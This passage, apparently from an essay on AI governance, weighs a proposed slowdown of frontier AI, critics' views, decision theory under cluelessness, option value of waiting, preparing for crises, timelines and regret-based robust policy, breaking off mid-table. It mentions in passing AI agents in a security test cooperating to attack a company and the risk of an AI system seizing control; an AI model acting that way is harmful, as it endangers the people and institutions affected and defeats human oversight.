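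A delay could also end with a dangerous jump, because factories would keep making chips while developers waited. If a developer normally trains one frontier model a year, each with 4.5 times as much computation as the last, skipping a year means the next model uses about 20 times as much as its predecessor (4.5² ≈ 20). Researchers would never see the model in between, which might have revealed a problem while it was still manageable. Companies that expected a long delay would probably buy fewer chips, which would make the jump smaller. Congress could limit the size of each step, but that would make the slowdown last longer.

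A delay would also harm sick people. If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, as assumed earlier, up to 6 million more people would die during a year's delay, or fewer if other countries' models prevented some of those deaths.

Several critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei as proposing to slow down to about 50, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. Over six generations of models, the number Häggström assumes, the waits add up to 12 weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, or 12 to 18 months in total, though the real delay would be shorter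 because people and older models could keep working. Häggström wants development to stop. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Amodei rejects both ideas in a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

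Other critics worry about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only rich laboratories can afford would protect them from competition, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators honest. If he is right, a slowdown might reduce the risk of losing control of AI while making it easier for a few people to entrench their power.

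Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But he doubts Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others copy its safety practices, because rivals also respond by racing harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### How little it takes to reverse the verdict

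A small model with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Let *w* be the probability that American developers are the first to build AI of some critical capability, *m* the risk of catastrophe if they are, and *k* the risk if a rival is. The total risk is

$$P = w \cdot m + (1-w) \cdot k$$

Suppose that without the slowdown *w* is 90%, *m* is 10% and *k* is 20%, which is higher than *m* because the rival is less careful or would use AI to make a dictatorship permanent. The total risk is then 9% + 2% = 11%. Now suppose the slowdown lowers *m* to 6%, because researchers use the time well, but also lowers *w* to 70%. The total becomes 4.2% + 6% = 10.2%, so the slowdown is slightly better.

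| Assumption | Total risk without slowdown | Total risk with slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| Slowdown lowers *w* to 60%, not 70% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| A jump in computation leaves *m* at 8%, not 6% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| *k* is 30%, not 20% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| *k* is 10%, not 20% | 10.0% | 7.2% |

Three of these four changes reverse the conclusion, and none is far-fetched. If the other starting figures stay the same, the slowdown helps only when *k* is below 24%, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a risk of 22% from one of 26%.

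The delayed medical benefits matter much less here. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, cutting its probability by 0.8 percentage points would prevent about ten times as many deaths in expectation as the delay could cause.

The last row of the table explains much of the disagreement. When *k* is 10%, a rival's AI is no more dangerous than American AI would be without a slowdown. The slowdown then reduces the risk no matter how much of the lead it gives up, as long as it makes American AI somewhat safer and Americans still have some chance of being first. People who think nobody knows how to control very capable AI should therefore worry less about losing the race than people who mainly fear an authoritarian government.

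### Does MacAskill show which way the effects go?

MacAskill's argument has a similar gap. One reviewer of his essays finds his case for lasting effects surprisingly strong, but sees no evidence that people can foresee whether those effects will be good. If medicine let people live forever, for example, it would certainly shape the future. But immortal people might learn from their mistakes and become far wiser, so it is unclear whether the change would be good. The reviewer also warns that a space treaty signed now could hinder a better one that people might write later with the help of more advanced AI.

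The criticism of MacAskill's mechanisms for keeping power is fair, because knowing that a regime could last a million years doesn't tell anyone which law would prevent or improve it. His defenders can answer that people can judge some changes without a complete forecast. If one person gaining permanent control over everyone else would usually be terrible, then testing for AI systems that secretly obey one person is probably good, even if nobody can say who would otherwise have used them. The reviewer partly agrees, and expects MacAskill's proposals to improve the future on average if this century does have such lasting effects. The defence is much weaker for a slowdown, which could make permanent control by one group either more or less likely.

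### Acting on a best estimate

One response to cluelessness, which Greaves takes seriously, is to settle on the most reasonable probabilities and act on them. On the standard view of rational belief, everyone should have a definite probability for each outcome, so cluelessness is just ordinary uncertainty.

For a policy with clear benefits now, this can be reassuring. In the earlier worked example, the audit rule was worth 1 unit in the meantime, and its long-run part was worth 3 units if it was sure to do good at the decisive moment. Let *g* be the probability that it does good there, and 1 − *g* the probability that it does equal harm. The rule's total value is

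$$V = 1 + 3(2g - 1)$$

This is positive if *g* is more than one third, so legislators should pass the rule even if they think it somewhat more likely to do harm than good in the long run. But if the stakes are ten times as large, the 3 becomes 30, and *g* has to be above 48%. When the long-run stakes are very high, clear benefits now can justify a rule that is more likely to do harm than good in the long run only if the odds are close to even.

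Readers of *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* debated whether a best estimate deserves this much trust. One argued that no single set of probabilities is easier to justify than all the others. The reply was that people who do their best to estimate expected value should still do better on average than people who follow any other available method. That may be true over many decisions whose results people eventually see, but a legislator who votes on a slowdown because 22% felt more natural than 26% won't see how the vote affects the far future.

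### Using several sets of probabilities

A legislator could instead use every probability that the evidence allows, such as any value of *k* from 15% to 30%. At 15%, the slowdown cuts the total risk from 10.5% to 8.7%. At 30%, it raises the risk from 12% to 13.2%.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing when the estimates disagree like this. A liberal rule permits an option unless some other option is better on every estimate, so the legislator may vote either way. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other option is better on any estimate, so both votes are wrong. On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either vote is permissible. She finds the third the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, though she isn't certain that the discomfort is rational.

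Two options can be incomparable in this way without being equally good. If they were equally good, any small advantage would make one better than the other. But even if the slowdown also had a guaranteed benefit worth a further 0.1 percentage points of risk, it would still look worse than doing nothing when *k* is 30%. The method therefore allows a legislature to do almost anything about a slowdown.

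It is more helpful for the audit rule. If the legislators' estimates of *g* range from 40% to 60%, the rule's value ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 units, so the rule is worth passing on every estimate. If they range from 25% to 75%, the value ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 units, and the clear benefit is no longer enough to settle whether to pass the rule.

Legislators can also change a policy until their estimates agree. Suppose tight chip controls limited the damage to the American lead, so that the slowdown lowered *w* only from 90% to 85%. The slowdown would then reduce the total risk whenever *k* was below 78%, which covers the whole range from 15% to 30%. This is the strongest argument for Amodei's pairing of a slowdown with chip controls, provided the controls work that well.

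### Setting some effects aside

In 2025 Jesse Clifton and colleagues proposed a different response, which they call bracketing. Roughly, people should set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. A donor can then support bednets because they protect children, without first deciding whether the world has too many people. The effects set aside may still be important, but people can't use them to decide what to do.

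Bracketing strongly favours policies with clear benefits now. An audit that prevents an accident helps the people the accident would have harmed, and under bracketing that is enough reason to have it. Bracketing sets aside the unknown long-run effects, however large they are, whereas with a best estimate or a set of probabilities they could overwhelm the benefit.

Setting aside everyone born later does little to settle whether the slowdown would be good, because its effect on people alive today is already unclear. With *k* between 15% and 30%, the slowdown could, in expectation, save 144 million of them or lead to 96 million more deaths among them.

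The result can also depend on how people sort the effects. Suppose an audit rule clearly protects Californians but has larger effects on everyone else that might be good or bad. If legislators sort the effects by place, they can set aside the rest of the world and pass the rule for the sake of Californians. If they sort by year, every year contains both the clear benefit and the larger unclear effects, so they must set aside every year and have no reason left to pass the rule. Sorting by person seems more natural, but laws change which people are born, and it isn't obvious how to count someone who would exist under only one of the options.

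### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that people can at least list what might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that they can't, and that this unawareness makes cluelessness much worse. In 2022, hardly anyone assessing AI policy would have listed hundreds of AI agents in a security test cooperating to attack another company. The possible outcomes over the next thousand years must include many that are stranger and more important.

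Adding "something else" to the list does not solve the problem, because nobody can say how good or bad it would be. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some unlisted outcome that makes an audit rule anything from 100 units better to 100 units worse. That adds between −5 and +5 units to the rule's expected value, enough to outweigh a total of 1.6. DiGiovanni thinks it is unjustified to settle on the midpoint, zero, as Greaves does with the old woman crossing the road. He argues that nobody can match an outcome they have never imagined with an equally likely opposite, and that the outcomes people have thought of are not a fair sample of the rest. He applies the argument even to strategies that look safe, such as doing more research.

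The argument is hard to answer if the aim is to improve the whole future, but few laws need such an ambitious justification. The doctors who planned the eradication of smallpox could not have listed everything that would follow from it, and hardly anyone thinks they should have waited until they could. The example shows that people can have good enough reasons to act without knowing whether the results will be good over 10,000 years. Greaves makes a related point about everyday decisions, such as which job to take or whether to have children. These also involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people use their judgement and aren't especially troubled.

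Legislators can therefore defend an audit rule by pointing to the accidents it should prevent in the next few years, even if DiGiovanni is right. A slowdown is harder to defend this way, because its drawbacks would be fairly certain and its main benefit is a lower risk of a catastrophe that may never come. At a minimum, its supporters need to show how much it would shrink the American lead.

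## Is it better to act now or to wait?

Nobody yet knows how much of its lead the United States would lose in a slowdown, so Congress might reasonably want to find out before it votes. But by then, companies and hospitals may depend so heavily on the newest models that slowing down would do far more damage. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they have seen the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

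In 1905 Los Angeles could have restricted cars easily, but nobody knew what they would do to the air. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust was a main cause of the city's smog. By then the city had spread out so far that most people needed a car to get to work. The pollution could still be controlled, but it took more than 20 years. In 1975 American carmakers started fitting catalytic converters, which cleaned up much of the exhaust.

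How serious the dilemma is depends on how fast people learn about a technology and how fast it becomes hard to change.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value delay before an irreversible decision, using the development of wild land as their example. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot get the valley back. If people may learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone for now preserves the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is called the option value of waiting, and it exists even for someone who has no particular dislike of risk.

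Suppose a government is deciding whether to replace the staff who process its benefit claims with AI agents, and that it could never rebuild the department afterwards. (The numbers are invented.) Deployment yields 10 units now. Later it yields another 30 with probability 0.6, or costs 50 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is

$$10 + 0.6 \times 30 - 0.4 \times 50 = 8$$

If the government waits, it forfeits the 10. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, deployment is then worth 18 − 20 = −2, so the government doesn't deploy and waiting yields 0, which is worse than deploying at once. But if somebody discovers the outcome before the government has to choose, the government deploys only in the good case, and waiting yields 0.6 × 30 = 18.

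The delay is the same in both cases, and waiting is worthwhile only because of what the government learns. If the probability of learning the answer during the wait is *L*, waiting is worth 18*L*, which exceeds 8 only when *L* is above 44%. Irreversibility matters just as much. If the government could bring back its staff as soon as it saw trouble, deploying now would yield 10 + 18 = 28, and it should not wait.

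### When nobody can undo inaction

Now suppose that a company is about to publish the weights of a new model, and that the numbers are the same. Nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. If the government does nothing, the model is deployed irreversibly, which is worth 8. If it bans publication for a while and learns in that time whether the model is dangerous, the result is worth 18. In this case, the government needs a law to keep its options open.

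"Wait and see" can mean delaying a deployment or, in the opposite sense, delaying regulation. A legislature that waits to regulate often lets someone else go ahead with a deployment.

Climate economists have studied the same reversal. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner must choose whether to cut emissions now or wait for better evidence of how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting lets the planner fit the cuts to the evidence, but cutting now is better once the penalty for irreversible damage is large enough. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best when they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon.

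Freitas-Groff's study of referendums suggests that laws can also be hard to undo, so a legislature has to compare the permanence of a law with the permanence of what it would prevent. That comparison clearly favors a two-year hold on publishing model weights, because the hold expires and publication is permanent. It is much closer for a licensing system that might protect today's leading companies for decades from rivals with safer designs.

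### Slow adoption under uncertain harm

Economists have begun to build these ideas into models of AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power, so a later disaster does more damage.

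As the years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch once

$$\text{yearly gain from switching} > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times \text{loss if the sector is stuck}$$

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Their numerical example starts *μ* at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and sets *λ* at 5% and *η* at 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

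The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting where the harm would be smallest. In the example this takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. (Applying their condition to these figures shows that the faster technology also gets started sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18.)

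There are two reasons to take longer to adopt a better technology, odd as that seems. First, the potential damage grows as the technology improves. Second, faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a delay of a few years matters less by comparison.

Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too fast, because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on using AI would slow every sector down without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving companies alone by barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

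These results are not a timetable. The model works only if the new technology's growth rate stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example, so it cannot describe an economy that AI causes to grow by 30% a year. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth calls for faster adoption, not slower. The model also leaves out rival countries that could pull ahead while one country waits. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

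### Learning by using AI

The case for waiting in that model depends on the assumption that people discover the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using AI and do so more reliably as its use spreads.

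Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does 40 units of damage in each. If people could learn nothing from using it, they should use it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they find out for certain whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. The second period is then worth 10 if AI is harmless and 0 if it isn't, so trying it is worthwhile up to a 40% probability of harm. (Gans's draft prints the formula for this threshold with a minus sign where his derivation gives a plus. The 40% uses the plus.) People who are somewhat pessimistic about AI should therefore adopt it sooner, to find out whether it is harmful.

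If people can't stop using AI once they have started, the best course may be a partial rollout. At a 25% probability of harm, using AI everywhere and using it nowhere are both worth 0 in this example. Using it in half of the economy is worth about 1.9, because people then have an even chance of noticing any harm, and if they notice it, they can keep AI out of the other half.

The table shows how Gans's results differ from what people should do in the first period if they could learn nothing.

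| | People learn by using AI | People learn in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| They can stop using it | Use more | No change |
| They cannot stop, and expect more good than harm | Use less | Use less |
| They cannot stop, and expect more harm than good | Use more, unless harm is very likely | No change |

Despite their different assumptions, Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that people who are optimistic about AI but can't reverse its use should start slowly. They disagree most clearly when people can reverse it, because then only learning by doing gives a reason to hurry.

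Neither assumption fits every harm. Before the public uses a model, testers can measure how good it is at breaking into computers, but they can't measure what AI will do to schools, because that depends on how teachers and students respond. Gans notes that generative AI might at first make assessment harder and discourage students, but over a longer period give them new, personalised ways to learn. Laboratory tests might show only the early effects.

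Learning by doing also works only if people survive the harm it causes. Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, most of which a country can recover from. His argument does not justify deploying a system widely to find out whether it will seize control. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that laboratories are not always isolated from the outside world.

Governments can also take steps that help whichever assumption is right. Better tests would let people learn more about AI without using it widely. Gans also suggests funding several different designs for AI, because by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that regulators have no practical alternative. Having alternatives ready would ease Collingridge's dilemma, since late change is difficult partly because nobody has developed a replacement.

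### Limiting the speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In the paper, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and nobody can scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure. The regulator doesn't know how much more the company knows or exactly what it wants.

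They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a government might let developers double their largest training run each year, instead of growing it 4.5-fold, and lower the cap after a bad test. The cap stops a company from going faster but lets it go slower. If a company with more to gain than society still chooses to go slower, it probably has bad news or is waiting to see whether there is any, and its caution leaves society no worse off. Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon later.

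This is a good argument against an all-or-nothing choice between racing and stopping. But the guarantee covers the worst case, not the average, and the analysis, like Acemoglu and Lensman's model, includes no foreign rival that could take advantage of the cap.

A pause can also give researchers time to make AI safer, but nobody knows how long they would need. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI under this uncertainty and notes that each fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. Suppose that researchers need either one year or five to make a system acceptably safe. If the government sets a maximum risk, the pause may last one year or five. If it sets a two-year deadline, everyone knows when the pause will end, but the system may still be dangerous. Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days fix the time, so the public would bear whatever risk remained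 at the end.

### If later decisions override today's

A legislator could accept all this and still doubt that a choice made in 2026 matters, because later policymakers will choose again. After a crisis, governments may scrap the existing rules. Governments in 2032 will also know more than today's. And if AI becomes far more capable than people, it may give better advice about AI policy than any living expert.

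Many details of AI policy are better decided later. An official who spends this year designing tests for the AI systems of 2035 is probably wasting the effort, since officials in 2034 could design better ones in much less time. But later officials will have to work with what earlier decisions have left them, and some of what they need takes years to build.

Acting early can build expertise that waiting does not. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models when a company should adopt AI, and distinguishes waiting from running a small pilot. A company that waits can buy a better model later, but it doesn't learn how to prepare its data or check the model's output. A pilot is better than waiting only if that knowledge is worth more than the pilot costs. The same reasoning applies to a state. If California waited until 2030 and then copied another state's audit law, it would still lack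 the experience that the other state's auditors had gained.

Data can be even harder to replace. If developers delete the records of how their agents behaved in 2026, no later government can study them. It also matters who holds the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco companies drowned out independent research on smoking and lung cancer when governments were deciding what to do, and how weaker federal rules then displaced stronger state ones. They don't accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they conclude that when evidence is scarce, governments should adopt policies that generate more of it.

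Even an extremely capable AI adviser would benefit from earlier work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could ask a later AI system to continue an unfinished research agenda. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. A half-finished plan for checking whether an AI adviser is honest would help in the same way, and people would need such a check before they could safely take its advice.

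The advice might also come too late. One contributor to a discussion of *Which questions can't we punt* thinks the future looks much worse if AI can't help with strategy in time. The contributor acknowledges that preparing for such a future may not be the best use of effort, because it might also be hard to improve. But people who plan to leave the hard questions to AI are betting that it will become a trustworthy adviser before it becomes dangerous.

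Near-term policy matters most for its effect on who holds power later. Better information and advice will help the public only if the people who receive them still have the authority to act on them and want to. An earlier decision may have taken that authority away. If by 2032 one company or a small group of officials controls the systems that a government depends on, a brilliant AI adviser will mostly help that company or those officials.

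The earlier worked example can include this inheritance. Suppose a later government is certain to replace every AI rule now in force. The gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ is then zero, so the rule itself has no long-run value. But suppose the later government must choose between a good rule and a bad one, and inheriting trained auditors and several years of data raises its chance of choosing well from 60% to 80%. With *q* at 10% and *S* at 100, as before, the auditors and data are worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units, compared with 3 for the rule in the earlier example. If they raise the chance only to 61%, they are worth 0.1 units.

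### Crises and prepared plans

A crisis is often the best chance to pass a law that opponents would normally block. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon called such moments policy windows. He argued that people recognise problems, experts develop proposals, and political moods shift largely independently. A window opens when a pressing problem and a receptive government appear at the same time, and it usually closes quickly. Experts seldom have time to develop a new proposal while a window is open, so the ones who succeed have usually been promoting theirs for years.

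The American banking crisis of 1933 shows how early preparation can make a fast response possible. By the time Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March, nearly every state had closed or restricted its banks. Officials in Herbert Hoover's Treasury and at the Federal Reserve had already drafted a proclamation to close all banks, based on a wartime law from 1917, but Hoover had been unwilling to issue it without Roosevelt's public support. Roosevelt used their draft within two days, and some of Hoover's officials stayed on to help write the Emergency Banking Act. Congress passed it on 9 March, after about 40 minutes of debate in the House. Sound banks began to reopen four days later, and people returned much of the cash they had withdrawn.

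The politicians they served had just left office, but the work of the officials who prepared the plan still shaped what the next government did. Roosevelt would surely have acted without them, though he might have taken weeks while the banks stayed shut.

This is only one case, though, and plans that were never used tend to be forgotten. Preparation also helps people whose proposals are bad or have already been rejected by a calmer legislature. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that officials had sought unsuccessfully in the 1990s. People who worry about what governments might do with AI in an emergency therefore have a reason to draft their own emergency law in advance, with limits on the powers it grants.

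Legislatures already have some draft AI policies to draw on, such as SB 1047's unused provisions on auditing and shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face gave politicians a reason to reconsider rules they had rejected. After a worse incident, they might have only a few days to do so.

### Short and long timelines

What people should prepare depends on how much time they have. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares people to a short-sighted person, because the further away a danger is, the less clearly they can see what form it will take. A person who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway, so all else being equal, specific work is worth more when the danger is close.

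But other kinds of work are more valuable if people do them early. Changing direction helps most before anyone has gone far the wrong way. Training is useful for longer if it comes first. An hour spent recruiting others might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another, though Ord was least sure how many years this requires. He thought specific research in 2014 might plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much.

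When Ord wrote, experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended concentrating on general preparation for about a decade. That decade is over, and the forecast dates are now much closer. By his reasoning, more effort should now go into specific measures, such as tests for the models that companies are about to release.

Governments also have reason to plan for later dates. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Ord gives AI about a one-in-five chance of transforming the world within five years, but his range of credible dates extends for a century. He warns officials against picking whichever date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a one-in-five chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also warns against waiting for forecasters to agree, because they probably won't until the change is under way, and by then only crude responses will remain.

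Ord wants governments to prepare for an early date somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least ready. He also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field. Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant when Allan Dafoe told him about it ten years ago, and governments now compete for people who work on it. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August that work aimed at an early date has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still favours a balanced mix of work.

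Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares the chance to make a difference if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If automation comes early, there is less time to recruit people and spend money well, but if it comes late, others have more time to solve the problem first. The note concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if automation is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work best suited to the near end of that range and money to the far end. Efforts to improve a future in which people stay in control probably achieve most if automation is more than 10 years away.

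This is partly because the dates lead to different futures. The note estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more with a 2035 date than with a 2027 one, mainly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the 2035 future is worth 55% to 90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. These figures rest on judgement, and someone who expects a different balance of power in 2045 could easily rank 2045 above 2035.

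A legislature can use the same approach to divide a budget. Suppose it can spend the money either on enforcing a rule for current models or on training inspectors. Enforcement is worth 6 units if the decisive moment comes within five years and 2 if it comes later, while training is worth 1 unit if the moment comes early and 8 if it comes later. With a one-in-five chance of an early date, the expected value is 2.8 units for enforcement and 6.6 for training. The legislature should prefer enforcement only if it puts the chance of an early date above about 55%.

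The legislature could also split the budget between the two plans. If half of the money achieves three quarters of each plan's benefit, the split is worth 0.75 × (2.8 + 6.6), or about 7.1 units, which is better than spending it all on training. The split also protects the legislature from the worst result of each plan: inspectors who are still in training when they are needed, or a rule written for models that nobody uses any more.

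Some measures help if AI's decisive moment comes early but do harm if it comes late, and no way of dividing the budget removes that conflict. Ord gives the example of the chip controls, which may help if the moment comes in 2028 but backfire if it comes in 2035, because China's own chip industry may be ahead by then. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was thinking mostly about shorter timelines.

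## Which choices hold their value across different futures?

If chip controls help in 2028 but backfire in 2035, the case for them depends on timing nobody knows. Legislators who can't predict AI's trajectory may prefer a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them.

### Searching for failures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), describes a way to find such policies with a computer. They designed it for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or how good each outcome would be. AI policy has all three problems. Their method leaves the probabilities until the end, whereas an ordinary analysis settles them first and then calculates the best policy.

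Analysts start with a candidate policy and use a computer to generate hundreds or thousands of futures by varying the assumptions. The computer then searches for futures in which the policy does badly compared with the alternatives. The analysts revise the policy to deal with those failures and run the search again. When they can't improve it further, they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify choosing a different policy.

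The analysts tried the method on protecting the environment during this century without holding back economic growth. Policies that fixed the level of effort in advance all failed in some futures, either by doing too little or by wasting money on drastic action that wasn't needed. The analysts then tried setting ten-year targets for pollution. This worked better, but if cutting pollution cost poor countries about ten times as much as it had in the past, meeting the targets wrecked their economies. A third version, called the Safety Valve, kept the targets but relaxed them whenever meeting them cost more than 1% of GDP a year.

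The Safety Valve did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated that people should abandon it for the best alternative only if they thought each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 would then have a combined probability of about 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures were equally likely. Politicians who put that probability at 3% and 9% can therefore still agree on the policy.

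The study was a demonstration with a simple model, and Lempert and colleagues don't offer it as environmental advice. A similar model of AI would need equations for how laws change what developers do, and the record since 2022 is too short to derive them from. But the same reasoning can be done by hand with three possible futures.

### A regret table

Suppose AI progress could be fast, steady or stalled, and a legislature has three options. It can pass a strict statute designed for fast progress, require incident reporting and hire experts to act on the reports, or do nothing new. The payoffs below are invented.

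| Option | Fast | Steady | Stalled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict statute | 10 | 2 | −4 | 7 |
| Incident reporting with state expertise | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| No new policy | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Regret is the gap between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best option would have achieved there. If progress is fast, reporting yields 6 and the statute 10, so reporting has a regret of 4. The statute does worst if progress stalls, when it yields −4 and doing nothing yields 3, a regret of 7. A legislature that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible should choose reporting, and it doesn't need to know how likely each future is. (The statistician Leonard Savage studied this rule around 1950. Lempert and colleagues use a looser version, which looks for small regrets across many futures and many views of what is valuable.)

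A legislature that is willing to use probabilities may choose differently. Let *p* be the probability of fast progress, and split the rest evenly between the other two futures. The expected values are

$$\text{statute} = 10p + \frac{1-p}{2}(2-4) = 11p - 1$$

$$\text{reporting} = 6p + \frac{1-p}{2}(5+2) = 2.5p + 3.5$$

The two are equal when *p* is 4.5/8.5, or about 53%. Someone who gives fast progress a higher probability than that should prefer the statute. Doing nothing is best only if the probability of stalled progress is above about 85%, again with the rest split evenly.

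The payoff of 10 also assumes that the statute survives in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the US Constitution places significant constraints on two strong measures, licences for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. If there is an even chance that a court would strike the statute down before it had any effect, leaving the state with no new policy, the statute's expected payoffs become 5, 1 and −0.5. Reporting is then better than the statute in all three futures.

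### Who chooses the futures

Someone who believed that AI progress could not stall would delete the stall column from the table. The statute's largest regret would then be 3 and reporting's would still be 4, so the statute would rank first even though the payoffs had not changed.

Lempert and colleagues found a similar problem in their own trial. A group of environmental researchers had used three scenarios to argue for a major shift in society's values. A slightly faster clean-up policy did well in all three, which seemed to make the shift unnecessary, but the policy could fail catastrophically when the assumptions behind one scenario changed a little. Lempert and colleagues therefore want the futures to be as varied as possible, and would rather include an implausible one than leave out one that matters.

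Adding an option can also change the answer. Suppose someone proposes an immediate ban on all AI development, which would yield 16 if progress is fast and −20 otherwise. Hardly anyone would choose it, since its largest regret is 25. But it raises the best achievable result under fast progress to 16, which increases reporting's largest regret to 10 while the statute's stays at 7. A lobbyist could therefore get the statute adopted by proposing the ban. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of Savage's rule, including that people can manipulate it, and leave the final choice to human judgement.

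Some dangers may also require a bet on one future. The original table could include a fourth future, in which developers lose control of a very capable AI system. If the statute is worth 100 there, because it would prevent a catastrophe, and reporting is worth 10, the regret rule favours the statute however unlikely that future is. If the other three futures are equally likely, expected value also favours the statute once the fourth is more than about 1.8% likely. A legislature seeking robust policies therefore still has reason to consider a drastic measure that would be wasteful in most futures. But this argument depends heavily on the value of 100. If the statute had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would be worth 10 in the fourth future, the same as reporting, and that future would give no reason to prefer it.

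Robustness can also become an excuse for weak measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call for policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Doing nothing passes that test in the original table because it never yields less than zero. But it has the worst regret score, because regret counts missed benefits as well as harms. Anyone who calls a policy robust should therefore say how much benefit would be lost in the future where people would most want a stronger one.

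### Six candidates

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Governments can use technical experts, the ability to evaluate models, systems for tracking progress, and international forums on any timeline, because none of these depends on a particular design of AI. Imposing strict safety requirements now makes sense only if transformative AI arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

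The next table sorts six widely discussed measures in a similar way. The entries are judgements.

| Measure | Fast | Steady | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
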